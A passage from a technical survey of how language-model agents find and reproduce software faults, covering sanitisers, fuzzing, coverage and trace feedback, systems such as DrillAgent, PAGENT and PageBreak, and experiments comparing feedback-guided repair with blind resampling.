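Three conventional tools that look for known patterns without running the program found none of the faults and raised a total of 469 false alarms. One failure of Claude Code shows why running the program is useful. Reading the source, Claude Code found the right line but dismissed the fault because the size of a block of memory and the length of a loop depended on the same number. It overlooked that the program multiplies that number by eight before requesting the memory, and for very large values the result wraps around and is too small. Veritas noticed the multiplication in the compiled code, and Valgrind reported the bad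 write when the Verifier ran the program.

The gap in the table somewhat overstates Veritas's advantage. Its designers built it for out-of-bounds errors, the only kind in the benchmark. They also compiled the test programs without optimisation, which keeps the machine code closer to the source than in most released software. Any finding that matched no listed fault counted as a false alarm, so some of Claude Code's 186 false alarms may be real faults. Of those 186, 131 came from a single image library. Both faults that Veritas missed were in matio, a library for Matlab files. RepoAudit found all five faults there, though Zheng and colleagues had given it only the relevant files.

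The remaining program versions produced 3,344 claims, too many to test them all. In a sample of 334, the agents wrongly confirmed two. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 20 wrong confirmations. The paper reports 2 false alarms in 957 claims, but the 957 include claims that the agents rejected, so the share of confirmed reports that are wrong must be higher.

On average, a claim cost $0.30 to write and $1.79 to test. Writing and testing all 623 claims therefore cost about $1,300, or $145 for each known fault, while an average Claude Code audit cost about $20. Zheng and colleagues expect that removing duplicate claims before testing would reduce the cost. They also ran Veritas on macOS and found a previously unknown out-of-bounds read in one of Apple's libraries, which is now listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

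### What a clean run leaves open

AFL++ raised no false alarms in that comparison, but it missed 18 of the 20 faults in eight hours on three processor cores. The sanitisers could probably have detected the missed faults, because Zheng and colleagues had documented them with AddressSanitizer and Valgrind when assembling the benchmark. AFL++ almost certainly never generated the inputs that trigger them. A sanitiser checks only the accesses that a run makes, so it cannot detect faults in code that never ran.

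A run can also reach the fault without producing a report. Given the date 202499017, which has a valid check digit, `days_for` looks up month 99, which lands 344 bytes past the end of the table. The redzone after a table of this size is only a few dozen bytes, so the address may belong to another variable that the program is allowed to use. The map then shows no forbidden bytes, so the check passes and the function returns whatever number it found. If the address falls in another array's redzone, the sanitiser stops the program but may describe the error relative to that array. The same mistake in the source can therefore produce a clear report, a confusing one or none, depending on the input and on how the compiler arranged the variables.

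AddressSanitizer normally puts no redzone between the fields of a C struct, so it misses a write that runs past one field into the next. It also does not detect data races or reads of uninitialised memory. LLVM has separate sanitisers for these, but they cannot be combined with AddressSanitizer in one build, so a tester has to compile the program again to use them. All of these sanitisers miss most errors in code compiled without their checks, such as a prebuilt library.

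It is hard to measure how much a checking tool misses. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, faced this problem with Alive2, which tries to prove that a compiler's optimisation leaves a function's behaviour unchanged. They could find false alarms by inspecting each error Alive2 raised, but a missed alarm produces no error to inspect. They needed pairs of functions that certainly behaved differently, so they generated a random function, changed it slightly, ran both versions, and kept the pairs whose results differed. If Alive2 accepted such a pair as equivalent, it had missed an alarm. Benchmarks of known faults serve the same purpose for sanitisers and the systems that rely on them, but they contain only faults that somebody has found by other means.

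A formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A year of fuzzing those programs without a crash could not establish that. A proof still covers only the property it states. For example, a proof that `days_for` never reads outside its table would not reveal that it wrongly returns 28 for February 2024.

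### Faults that break no general rule

The February error differs in kind from the bad read. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, which every program should satisfy, from arbitrary properties, which belong to one program. Memory safety is universal, so one sanitiser can check every C program. A rule such as "every voter can vote only once" applies to one system, so somebody has to write the check for it.

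*Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a bug that caused no crash and broke no memory rule. An older version of Rust's regular-expression library was asked to search "zabb" for either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". It should have matched the whole text, but it returned "b". Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no way of knowing the right answer. The usual remedy is to write a second version of the algorithm that is slow but simple, and compare the two. Matklad wrote a new fuzzer, which found a different bug in the same version of the library and then the one it was looking for. Matklad calls the article's argument very weak, having already known that the bug existed and that a fuzzer could find it.

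Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests how well language models find logic bugs, which it defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. It compares four methods. In code review, an agent reads the program and looks for mistakes. In an informal proof, the model argues that the code is correct, and a gap in the argument may point to a bug. The other two methods are symbolic execution and fuzzing with checks written by the model.

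Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports the results of a test on 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite, the compression libraries zstd and brotli, and the PNG library image-png. The researchers ran each method three times on each bug. In one setting, they told the model, Claude Mythos 5, which rule the program broke.

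| Method | Bugs found when told the rule (of 21) | Bugs found without it (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution | 13 | not given |
| Fuzzing with the model's checks | 1 | not given |

Knowing the rule nearly doubled code review's score and more than doubled informal proof's. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what the program is supposed to do, and a sanitiser does not help with that.

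The result for fuzzing is harder to explain, because the model knew the rule and still found only one bug. This is probably because fuzzing takes more work. The model has to turn the rule into a check that a computer can run, and the fuzzer then has to find an input that fails the check. For example, a database should return the same rows whether or not it uses an index. A reader can go through the code that handles indexes and look for a case it overlooks. A fuzzer needs a valid table, a suitable index and a query that happens to involve that case, and the check has to run the query with and without the index. Symbolic execution doesn't rely on luck to find the right input, but it has trouble with large programs. The choice of bugs may also have put fuzzing at a disadvantage, since all four projects process input that is easy to fuzz and their developers had probably already found many of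 the bugs that a fuzzer can reach.

This does not necessarily contradict the success of the property-testing agent of Maaz and colleagues, or Anthropic's statement in its account of that project that property-based testing can catch many classes of the logic bugs that cause vulnerabilities. The two studies measure different things. Maaz and colleagues counted how many of the agent's reports were valid, and a method can do well on that measure while missing most of the bugs that exist. The December study began with known bugs and counted how many each method found.

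Newer models did much better without the hint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that progress may come from memory, because newer models remember some of the old bugs from their training data. Memory is less likely to explain the 316 bugs outside the test set that the models and methods found in the same old versions. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and the researchers are reporting the other 127 to the developers.

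They also used informal proofs on the eBPF verifier, the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs supplied by users are safe to run. Antipov reports more than a hundred violations of the verifier's correctness rules, which the kernel's developers have been fixing in recent months. When a verifier wrongly approves a program, it has missed an alarm in Regehr and Livinskii's sense, and nothing crashes at that moment. Anthropic advises defenders to begin with code review and proofs.

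A finding from code review or an informal proof is only a claim until a run confirms it. Google's PageBreak makes and tests such claims about web applications. *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* (Česáková, 2026) summarises Google's account of the system, which began as a pilot in November 2025 and became a regular internal tool in January 2026. An agent looks for ways an attacker could cause dangerous behaviour and passes each hypothesis to a separate validator, which is not written by AI and tries the attack in a running application.

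PageBreak has mainly found cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws, in which a web application lets an attacker's code run in the browser as if it were part of the site. XSS breaks no memory rule, but a program can observe its effect. The validator puts a piece of JavaScript into the input and checks whether the browser runs it. Google says this brings false alarms close to zero for the types of flaw the validator covers. PageBreak has found more than 500 XSS flaws in Google's own applications, though Google has not published a full list of the affected applications or a breakdown by severity.

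何 (2026) reports in *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞* that only two flaws turned up in applications built on Google's "high-assurance" web frameworks. The low number suggests that preventing such flaws by design works better than searching for them later. Google says small companies would find PageBreak, its AI system for finding security flaws, hard to copy because it depends on a single repository for all of Google's code and on a large internal scanning system.

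Like a sanitiser, a validator of this kind can confirm only faults whose effects its designers knew how to observe. If an application showed one customer's invoice to another, no foreign script would run, so the XSS check would miss the fault.

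## Coverage and traces as signals of progress

Most runs in a feedback loop trigger no fault. For these runs, the oracle can return only "failure", so the model's next attempt depends on what else the scaffold recorded. For example, a model looking for the bad read in `days_for` would get "failure" both for a date that the program rejected at its first check and for a date that was wrong by one digit.

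### What a run without a crash can return

The date 202413010, with its wrong check digit, shows how much evidence a harmless run can leave.

| Signal | For 202413010 | What a model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | 0 | The sanitiser found no error |
| Printed output | −1, if the harness prints the result | The function probably rejected the date |
| Functions reached | `days_for` ran | The date got as far as the function |
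| Lines reached | The last two lines never ran | The function never looked up the month |
| Branches taken | The check-digit condition was true once and never false | The check digit was wrong |
| Values compared | 3 and 0 | The check digit should have been 3 |

An exit code is the number a program passes to the operating system when it ends, and 0 usually means nothing went wrong. It only distinguishes a crash from other outcomes. A scaffold can also report the running time, which is useless for a function this short. In a large program, though, a run that ends almost at once suggests that an early check rejected the input.

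A trace is a more detailed record that lists the steps of a run in order, often with the values of the variables at each step. For this date, a trace would show the sum growing from 2 to 13 over eight additions. Coverage records only which parts ran and how often.

Fuzzers usually store coverage in a form that a language model can't use. The compiler gives each jump in the program an arbitrary position in a long table, and each run adds to the counters at the positions it passes. This is enough for the fuzzer, which only has to detect when a run raises a counter that had always been 0. But a model can't connect "position 41,207 changed from 0 to 1" to the source code in its context. It can work out what to change if the feedback describes code it has read, such as "the check-digit condition on line 8 was true."

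Li and colleagues count this translation among the three main difficulties in getting a model to reproduce a fault. Their system, DrillAgent, uses LLVM's source-based coverage instead of the fuzzer's table because it links each counter to a section of source code. The compiled program writes its counts to a binary file after every run, and a tool in the scaffold matches the counts to source lines and prints the result as text.

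### Reaching the faulty function

DrillAgent reproduces faults that somebody has already reported. Its tasks come from *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 200 published faults from 29 C and C++ projects. The agent receives the source code, a description of the fault and a sanitiser report, and it has to write an input that makes the sanitiser report the right type of error in the expected place. The model therefore starts with most of the claim about the fault, but it has to work out how to reach it. The best of the three agents that Lee and colleagues tested, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 18.0% of the tasks. They attribute the failures partly to feedback, because long build logs and other irrelevant output hid the important information and the agents did not use a debugger.

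DrillAgent first prepares the information it will later compare with each run. The sanitiser report contains the chain of function calls that led to the fault, but compilation can shift the line numbers. A model corrects them so that each entry points to the line where one function calls the next. The model also writes an explanation of the fault's cause, which stays in the context for the rest of the task.

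The scaffold then checks that the coverage and sanitiser copies of the program work as intended, because a build script can accept the necessary compiler options and then override them a few lines later. The resulting program compiles and runs normally but records no coverage and reports no memory errors, so every input looks like a failed attempt. DrillAgent searches the compiled file for names that LLVM's coverage and sanitiser code leaves there. If a project starts through a shell script, DrillAgent finds the program the script runs and checks that instead.

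During path exploration, the model tries only to reach the faulty function. Suppose that function is `days_for`, in a calendar program where `main` calls `read_file`, which calls `parse_event`, which calls `days_for`. The coverage summary after each run lists only the functions on that chain. If `parse_event` ran and `days_for` did not, something in `parse_event` prevented the call, and line-by-line detail for that function can reveal the condition responsible.

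The scaffold supplies the summary automatically because it is hard to get a model to use a coverage tool consistently and well. The model decides when to make the detailed queries. Across all 190 tasks, it averaged 7.8 of these queries per task, out of about 100 tool calls, most of which read source code. That average includes tasks the model solved on the first attempt and tasks where the program failed to compile.

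DrillAgent saves any input that reaches the last three functions on the chain, because such an input has passed most of the program's format checks. The crash-triggering stage starts from these saved inputs, so the model does not have to rebuild a valid file each time. In this stage, coverage helps explain why an input that reaches the right function does not cause a crash.

An old fault in GPAC, a library for multimedia files, shows the difference this can make. The faulty code runs only when the program merges the pieces of a video stored in fragments. Li and colleagues asked OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, to trigger the fault. They gave it the same Claude Sonnet 4.5 model as DrillAgent and no spending limit. After 74 steps it had not succeeded. It had alternated between malformed files, which the program rejected, and valid files that never reached the merging code.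 It could not learn from ordinary output such as "invalid file", or from the absence of a crash, that the valid files were closer. DrillAgent collected well-formed files that came near the fault and triggered it in the third round of refinement.

### How much the coverage helped

DrillAgent reproduced 55 of 190 tasks (28.9%). Ten of the original 200 tasks were excluded because their sanitiser reports had no source lines. In 12 more tasks, DrillAgent crashed the program in a way that did not match the report, for example with an overflow where the report described a memory leak. These did not count as reproductions.

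The paper reports that DrillAgent solved 52.8% more tasks than the best earlier agent, comparing its 55 with the 36 listed on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The SEC-bench paper, *Can LLM Agents Solve Critical Security Challenges?* (2025), dates the leaderboard entries to May 2025 and shows that they ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the gain comes from DrillAgent's newer model. A fairer test ran OpenHands and DrillAgent with the same model on 60 randomly chosen tasks.

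| System | Spending limit per task | Solved (of 60) | Actual cost per task | Cost per success | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrillAgent | $1.50 | 15 | $1.93 | $7.72 | 11.8 |
| OpenHands | $1.50 | 6 | $1.53 | $15.30 | 3.2 |
| OpenHands | none | 18 | $6.04 | $20.13 | 7.7 |

With the limit, DrillAgent solved two and a half times as many tasks as OpenHands, though it overran the limit and spent about a quarter more. Without the limit, OpenHands solved three more tasks than DrillAgent had with it, at nearly three times the cost per success. An agent can evidently make up for poorer feedback by trying for longer. Li and colleagues did not run DrillAgent without the limit, so we don't know whether it would then solve more tasks than OpenHands or only solve them more cheaply.

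OpenHands also lacks DrillAgent's fixed stages and its written account of the cause, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. To measure that effect, Li and colleagues reran DrillAgent on 30 tasks it had solved, removing one component at a time. According to the paper's bar chart, it solved 17 of them without coverage queries and 15 without the account of the cause. When a single agent did the work of both stages, it solved 20.

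The drop from 30 to 17 overstates the effect of coverage. The full system scores 30 because the test contains only tasks that it had solved, and the selection favoured tasks that no other system had solved. Models vary from run to run, so the full system would probably miss some of these tasks on a second attempt. If two identical agents each solved such tasks six times in ten, and the test kept 30 tasks that the first had solved, the second would solve about 18 of them. The selection also leaves out any task that only the reduced version could have solved. Coverage probably helps, but this test can't measure how much.

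### Coverage combined with static analysis

In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) give their agent, PAGENT, less information to start with. It receives the source code, build instructions and the line where a fault may be, but no description or sanitiser report. To compensate, PAGENT runs a static analysis, which examines the code without executing it, before the model begins.

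The analysis finds the functions that outside input can reach and drops the rest. It then applies rules for 12 kinds of error, such as reading outside an array or dividing by zero. For the suspect line, it records the type of error, the chain of calls that leads there and a condition that a harmful input must violate, such as an index staying inside its array. In Revelio, a model has to guess most of this information.

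The record can still be misleading. Programs often choose which of several functions to call only at run time, and the analysis then lists every function with matching argument types. The analysis also doesn't work out which branch conditions an input must satisfy along the chain, and it may flag a harmless line.

If an input causes no crash, PAGENT returns the exit code, the running time and the name of the harness file that ran. The file name helps because a project can contain many harnesses whose main functions share a name. PAGENT also writes a coverage report showing the percentage of each function's lines, branches and regions that ran. A region is a stretch of code that the compiler counts as one unit.

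One of the paper's examples concerns GNU Binutils, a collection of tools for working with compiled programs. It includes disassemblers, which turn machine code back into readable instructions, for many processors. The suspect line was in the disassembler for the TIC30, a Texas Instruments chip. The static record identified the right function, but the model's input selected the disassembler for a related chip, the TIC4X. The coverage report showed that the TIC4X file had run and the faulty function had not. The model corrected the processor setting in its input, reached the function and triggered the fault.

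This mistake would have been hard to find from an exit code alone. One would also expect a harmless run from the right disassembler and the wrong instruction, so the model could have spent its whole budget changing the instruction.

Coverage percentages can be informative even when a function runs. In another Binutils task, a parsing function had executed 19% of its lines and under 4% of its branches. The model concluded that parsing had failed near the start, and it found the mistake in its own file that had caused the failure.

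Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT on 203 CyberGym faults from ten projects. They report that it succeeded on 64.6% of them using DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, though their counts for the separate projects add up to 130, or 64.0%. The best of CyberGym's own agents, using GPT-5, solved 56, although it had a description of each fault and the chain of calls from a real crash. Just over half of the faults come from Binutils, where PAGENT solved 64 and the GPT-5 agent solved 19. The gap was smaller on the other nine projects, where PAGENT solved 66 of 98 faults and the GPT-5 agent solved 37.

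The count may also be too high. PAGENT counts an input as a success if it crashes the unrepaired program, and Desai and colleagues checked by hand only the crashes with certain exit codes to see whether they came from the right fault. They also report 32 inputs that crashed both the unrepaired and repaired versions. CyberGym's own rule would reject these.

The ablations give only relative changes. Static analysis alone raised the number of successes over an unguided agent by 132.9% with DeepSeek 3.1 and by 57.7% with DeepSeek 3.2. Removing run-time feedback from the full system cut the number by about 25% and 42%, respectively. These changes imply roughly 28 successes for the unguided agent, 65 with static analysis and 86 with both for DeepSeek 3.1, and about 48, 75 and 130 for DeepSeek 3.2. Run-time feedback thus added about 20 tasks for DeepSeek 3.1 and 55 for DeepSeek 3.2, which suggests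 that a better model can make more use of the same feedback. The paper doesn't explain whether the agent without run-time feedback still saw the exit code, so some of the gain may come from the exit code.

Later systems have taken other approaches to the same benchmark. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a model to write short strategies for the agent that does the work, and reports that this works better than static-analysis guidance on held-out CyberGym tasks. Models have also improved. On 5 November 2026, the leading model on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, scored 80.36%. The success rates of DrillAgent and PAGENT are therefore out of date, and neither paper shows how much coverage helps a current model.

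### When coverage misleads

A run can reach the faulty line without triggering the fault, so coverage can't distinguish the harmless date 202405014 from the harmful 202413013. Recording the values in each comparison wouldn't distinguish them either, because the function never compares the month with anything. To tell them apart, a model would need a trace or a debugger that shows the month, which is 5 in the first run and 13 in the second.

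It is unclear whether models use a debugger in this way when they have one. In *Scaling Security Testing by Addressing the Reachability Gap*, Sapia and Böhme (2026) compared the two kinds of feedback on an easier problem, in which an agent running GPT-4 had to make a program execute a chosen function. They picked the five most complex functions in each of five systems, including the web server nginx and a file-system driver in the Linux kernel, and allowed $10 per attempt. With coverage, the agent was told after each attempt which functions had run, and could request details of one, including the values in its comparisons. With the debugger, it could inspect whatever it chose.

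The agent reached ten functions with each kind of feedback and 14 with at least one of them. With the debugger, it took 19 more steps on average. It mostly set breakpoints to check whether the run reached a function, which it could have read from the coverage list, and it never inspected a variable's value. In three cases it reached the function without detecting that it had. The agent used GPT-4, an old model, and a current one might use a debugger better. Still, the experiment supports DrillAgent's approach of supplying the basic facts automatically.

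In 10 of the 14 successes, a well-chosen input was not enough, and the agent first had to edit configuration files, create other files or start a supporting service. Coverage can show that a feature never ran, but the model has to work out that the feature is switched off.

Sapia and Böhme then used a fuzzer to vary the executions the agent had found. Across four programs, the agent reached 61 of 80 chosen functions, and two-hour fuzzing runs from those points uncovered one new vulnerability. Nobody knew how many faults those functions contained, so the result doesn't show how many the fuzzer missed. But it suggests that much searching can remain after a run reaches the right function.

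Coverage can also rise while the search gets no closer to the fault. In the calendar program, a file with more kinds of event would execute more code, so a model tracking total coverage would see steady improvement even if every month in the file were valid. Desai and colleagues found this problem in PAGENT, which tried to maximise coverage along the path to the suspect line and ended up in code unrelated to the fault. They believe this is the main source of the 32 inputs that crashed the repaired programs as well as the original ones. Some of these inputs may reveal incomplete repairs or unknown faults, which is useful to a developer, but they don't confirm the hypothesis under test.

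DrillAgent reduces this risk by summarising only the functions on the way to the fault. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish, in their benchmark, between feedback on the distance to one chosen branch and a list of everything still uncovered. Such a list suits a search for unknown faults, which has no chosen location to reach.

Even feedback aimed at a target may do little more than save time. In *SyzHarness* (2026), a model writes a harness for a known fault in the Linux kernel, and a fuzzer searches for the exact values that trigger it. After each attempt, the model receives feedback on how close the run came to the faulty code. The system reproduced 47 of 60 faults with this feedback and 46 with five attempts without it, though the feedback allowed it to reproduce many of the faults earlier. Similarly, in the OpenHands comparison, an agent without coverage caught up once it had a larger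 budget.

A model may gain more from a description of the fault than from coverage. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced more than half of 100 kernel vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed. Changing the agents' tools made little difference, but the commit message, in which a developer explains the fix, was critical. In DrillAgent's ablation, removing the explanation of the fault's cause reduced the number of tasks solved slightly more than removing coverage did.

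### How much of a run to show

A model reads its context as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and a loop adds more tokens after every run. *FIKA* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to reach particular calls in Java programs. For one path in PDFBox, a library for PDF files, the outputs and feedback from all attempts came to 32,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 for the feedback from the latest attempt alone.

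The simplest remedy is to clear the coverage record before each interaction with the program, as Sapia and Böhme do, so that the list of functions reflects only the latest interaction. This keeps the list short and makes it clear which action reached which functions. But the list no longer shows when an earlier attempt got further, so the model can miss this unless its context still includes the earlier result or the scaffold saves the better input, as DrillAgent does.

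*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) instead lets its agent test up to 40 batches of inputs and request a trace only after 15 batches have failed. This avoids generating traces for easy faults, but an agent that misunderstands the route to a fault from the start must go through 15 failed batches before it can see where its runs went.

Another model can condense the record. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a system that generates tests for deep-learning software, with one model analysing the feedback and another writing the next test from the analysis. The tests found more bugs and achieved 4.78% more coverage when the second model received these summaries rather than the raw feedback. The coverage gain is modest, and a model's summary can omit an important line or describe the run incorrectly. An ordinary program produces DrillAgent's function list by copying measured counts, so the list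 can omit details but can't invent them.

Full traces have helped models less than their detail would suggest. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not consistently repair faulty programs better with a trace in the prompt than with only the error. On one set of programs, showing just a failing test worked better by several percentage points. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) found that giving the model one trace led to more repairs than giving it all the available traces, and that the model mentioned the traces less often when it received all of them.

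## Revising after a failed run, or starting afresh

After a failed run, a scaffold can show the model its failed attempt and the result, or it can discard both and repeat the original question. Repeating the question can produce a different and sometimes correct answer, because the model's output is partly random. To find out whether seeing the failed run helps, a researcher therefore has to know how often the model succeeds on a fresh attempt.

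### What extra attempts achieve without feedback

Suppose a model has noticed that month 13 breaks `days_for` but can't do the addition, so it guesses the check digit. Each guess has a probability p = 0.1 of being right. If the scaffold asks k times and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because the loop fails only if all k guesses fail. Five guesses succeed 41% of the time. Someone who compared a five-round loop with a single attempt could see the success rate rise from 10% to 41% and credit the feedback, even if the model had ignored every word of it. The right comparison is with five blind attempts.

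The formula holds only if every task is equally hard. If half the tasks had a success probability of 0.2 and the rest had none, the average would still be 10%, but five attempts would solve only 34% of all tasks. Researchers therefore measure the success rate of blind resampling instead of calculating it. They also have to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, because at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely next word and repeated attempts give much the same answer.

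The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave short Python problems to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It solved 56.6% of them at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing the model its failed program and the test output, it solved 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. With up to eight blind retries, it solved 74.9%. (If each problem had had the same 56.6% chance, nine blind attempts would have solved about 99.9%, so the problems evidently differ a great deal.)

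Early work on feedback loops often compared them with weaker baselines. Chen and colleagues reported that Self-Debugging could match baselines that used more than ten times as many candidate programs, but those baselines had to choose one program per task, usually by majority vote on the results. On database queries, debugging a single query matched a vote among 16. This is a good reason to debug when nothing can check the answer. When a reliable oracle is available, the loop can skip the vote and stop at the first candidate that passes.

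Their results also suggest that the details of the feedback often mattered less than one might expect. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4 solved 72.8% at the first attempt, 78.8% when the scaffold reported only that a program was wrong, and 80.6% when given the test results, so most of the gain came without details of the failure. Details helped more when GPT-4 translated programs from C++ to Python. It solved 80.9% when told only that a program was wrong and 88.8% when given the test results. On these two benchmarks, 60–70% of the successful repairs corrected a wrong output in a program that was already close to right.

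### How much a failed run can reveal

In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn measure feedback in bits. They treat the faulty line in a program as an unknown, L. If n lines are equally likely to be at fault, the uncertainty H(L) is log₂ n bits, which is 5 bits for 32 lines. The information in a piece of feedback o is the amount by which it reduces that uncertainty:

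I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

A run produces a trace τ of every intermediate value. The last of these is the returned value y, and comparing y with the expected answer gives the verdict b, which is either pass or fail. Each is calculated from the one before, and a calculation can lose information about the fault but can't add any. Therefore

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

A pass/fail verdict gives at most one bit of information, and usually far less. Suppose a model is choosing among 1,000 equally likely edits, of which one is correct. Finding it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Ten verdicts would be enough if each could rule out half of the remaining edits. But testing one edit gives only about 0.011 bits on average, because the test nearly always fails. After a failure, 999 candidates remain, and the uncertainty has fallen by about 0.0014 bits.

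For example, the check digit in `days_for` has ten possible values, so a model that guesses blindly finds it within five attempts 41% of the time, as above. A model that sees whether each guess was right, and never repeats a failed digit, finds it within five attempts 50% of the time. A model that sees a trace of its first failed run can read off the sum, 13, and get the digit right on its second attempt.

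The inequality limits what a model could learn from feedback, and a real model may learn much less. The one value that matters can be hard to find in a long trace. But a trace spares the model from working out the values itself. In Adnan and Kuhn's example, a model that simulates each step of a program correctly 98% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake.

How often revision succeeds also depends on the type of failure. A crash usually happens near the mistake, and the error message gives the line, whereas a failed test gives only the line of the test. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models tried to repair their own failed programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and about 45% of wrong answers. In program analysis, a sanitiser helps by turning many silent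 errors into reports that include a line number.

### Traces compared with fresh attempts

Adnan and Kuhn first ran an ordinary repair loop on four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On each task, a model had one initial attempt and up to five repairs, and received an error message after each failure. They kept the model-task pairs for which the loop ended with a wrong answer.

They then tried two ways of solving these cases. In one, they restarted the loop, but after each wrong answer they showed the model its program with the values from the first failing test written beside the lines that produced them. In the other, they asked the original question six times without feedback.

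| Benchmark | Type of task | Cases | Solved with traces | Solved by fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Python tasks that use many libraries | 1,014 | 299 (29.5%) | 227 (22.4%) |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 40 | 21 (52.5%) | 20 (50.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | competitive programming | 449 | 22 (4.9%) | 29 (6.5%) |

The paper's abstract and conclusion give 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, which would be about 271 cases. The table's counts for the four models (93, 85, 63 and 58) add up to 299, or 29.5%, and the paper does not explain the lower figure. Traces lead on that benchmark with either figure.

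Given the same number of calls, fresh attempts solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench cases that the repair loop had failed. This doesn't show that resampling is better than an ordinary repair loop, because Adnan and Kuhn selected only cases where the loop had failed. Running the same loop again would probably have solved some of them too. The comparison between traces and fresh attempts avoids this bias, since they used neither method to select the cases. Even so, about a third of the successes with traces came on the new loop's first attempt, before the model had seen a trace.

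The advantage of traces grew with the size of the model. On BigCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 93 cases with traces and 84 by fresh attempts, while the 72-billion-parameter model solved 58 with traces and 34 by fresh attempts. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model tends to write the same wrong program when asked again, so it needs new information to work from. The cases that larger models fail to solve at first are also harder.

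Traces also made the models less likely to resubmit a failed program unchanged. On BigCodeBench, they resubmitted the same program in 28% of repairs with error messages and 8% with traces. These resubmissions waste attempts unless the program's behaviour varies from run to run.

LiveCodeBench is different partly because it hides some of its tests. When a program fails a hidden test, the model is told only that it failed, and the scaffold has no visible input to trace. But traces also made little difference on the public tests, all of which the models passed in 28.5% of cases with traces and 27.8% with the ordinary loop. Adnan and Kuhn think that in competitive programming the model more often misreads the problem or chooses the wrong algorithm, so the trace accurately records a program that carries out the wrong plan. They did not label the causes of individual failures, so this is only a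 plausible explanation. They also tested one family of models and ran each configuration once.

### When a model sees its own failed attempt

Verma separated the parts of the feedback to see which of them help. The experiment used 378 problems from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Each retry used one of four prompts:

- The blind prompt repeated the original problem.
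- The placebo prompt added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong. Like a sugar pill, it resembles the real treatment but lacks the supposed active ingredient, which here is the test result.
- The feedback prompt added the failed program, the failing input, and the expected and actual results.
- The reflection prompt also told the model to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

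The table gives the percentage of problems solved after up to eight retries.

| Model size (parameters) | First attempt only | Blind | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models scored 6 to 7 points lower when shown their failed program than with blind resampling. Adding the test results to the failed program made no measurable difference at any model size, even though the feedback quoted inputs from the tests that Verma used for scoring, which could only have helped. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences between the prompts were small enough to be chance.

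Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When a model sees a failed program, it tends to make small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. Verma counted a retry as near-identical if its similarity score with the previous program was above 0.95. Between 33% and 68% of retries were near-identical when the prompt included the failed program, compared with 2% to 14% for blind resampling. Reflection reduced near-identical retries by about a third and did best of the three prompts that included the program, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling.

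Prompt length alone does not seem to explain the penalty in small models. When Verma added two solved examples from other problems, which lengthened the prompt by a similar amount, the pass rate changed very little. Verma had run the models in a compressed form that fits on a home graphics card, but compression is probably not the cause either. When Verma repeated the experiment with the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap between feedback and blind resampling was 6.3 points, compared with 6.1 originally. The penalty also appeared in two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder. The placebo prompt did 13.8 points worse than blind resampling with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points worse with the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

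Across all six configurations, the penalty was smaller for models that solved more problems at the first attempt, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point, so anchoring to it does less harm. But the correlation also arises partly because a better model has fewer failures to retry, so a bad retry prompt affects fewer problems. Dividing each penalty by the share of problems that needed a retry gives 14–18% for the four configurations with 3 billion parameters or fewer, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the largest Qwen model. This adjusted penalty is still smaller for the two largest models, but it does not decline steadily among the smaller ones.

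### Placebos on problems a model usually fails

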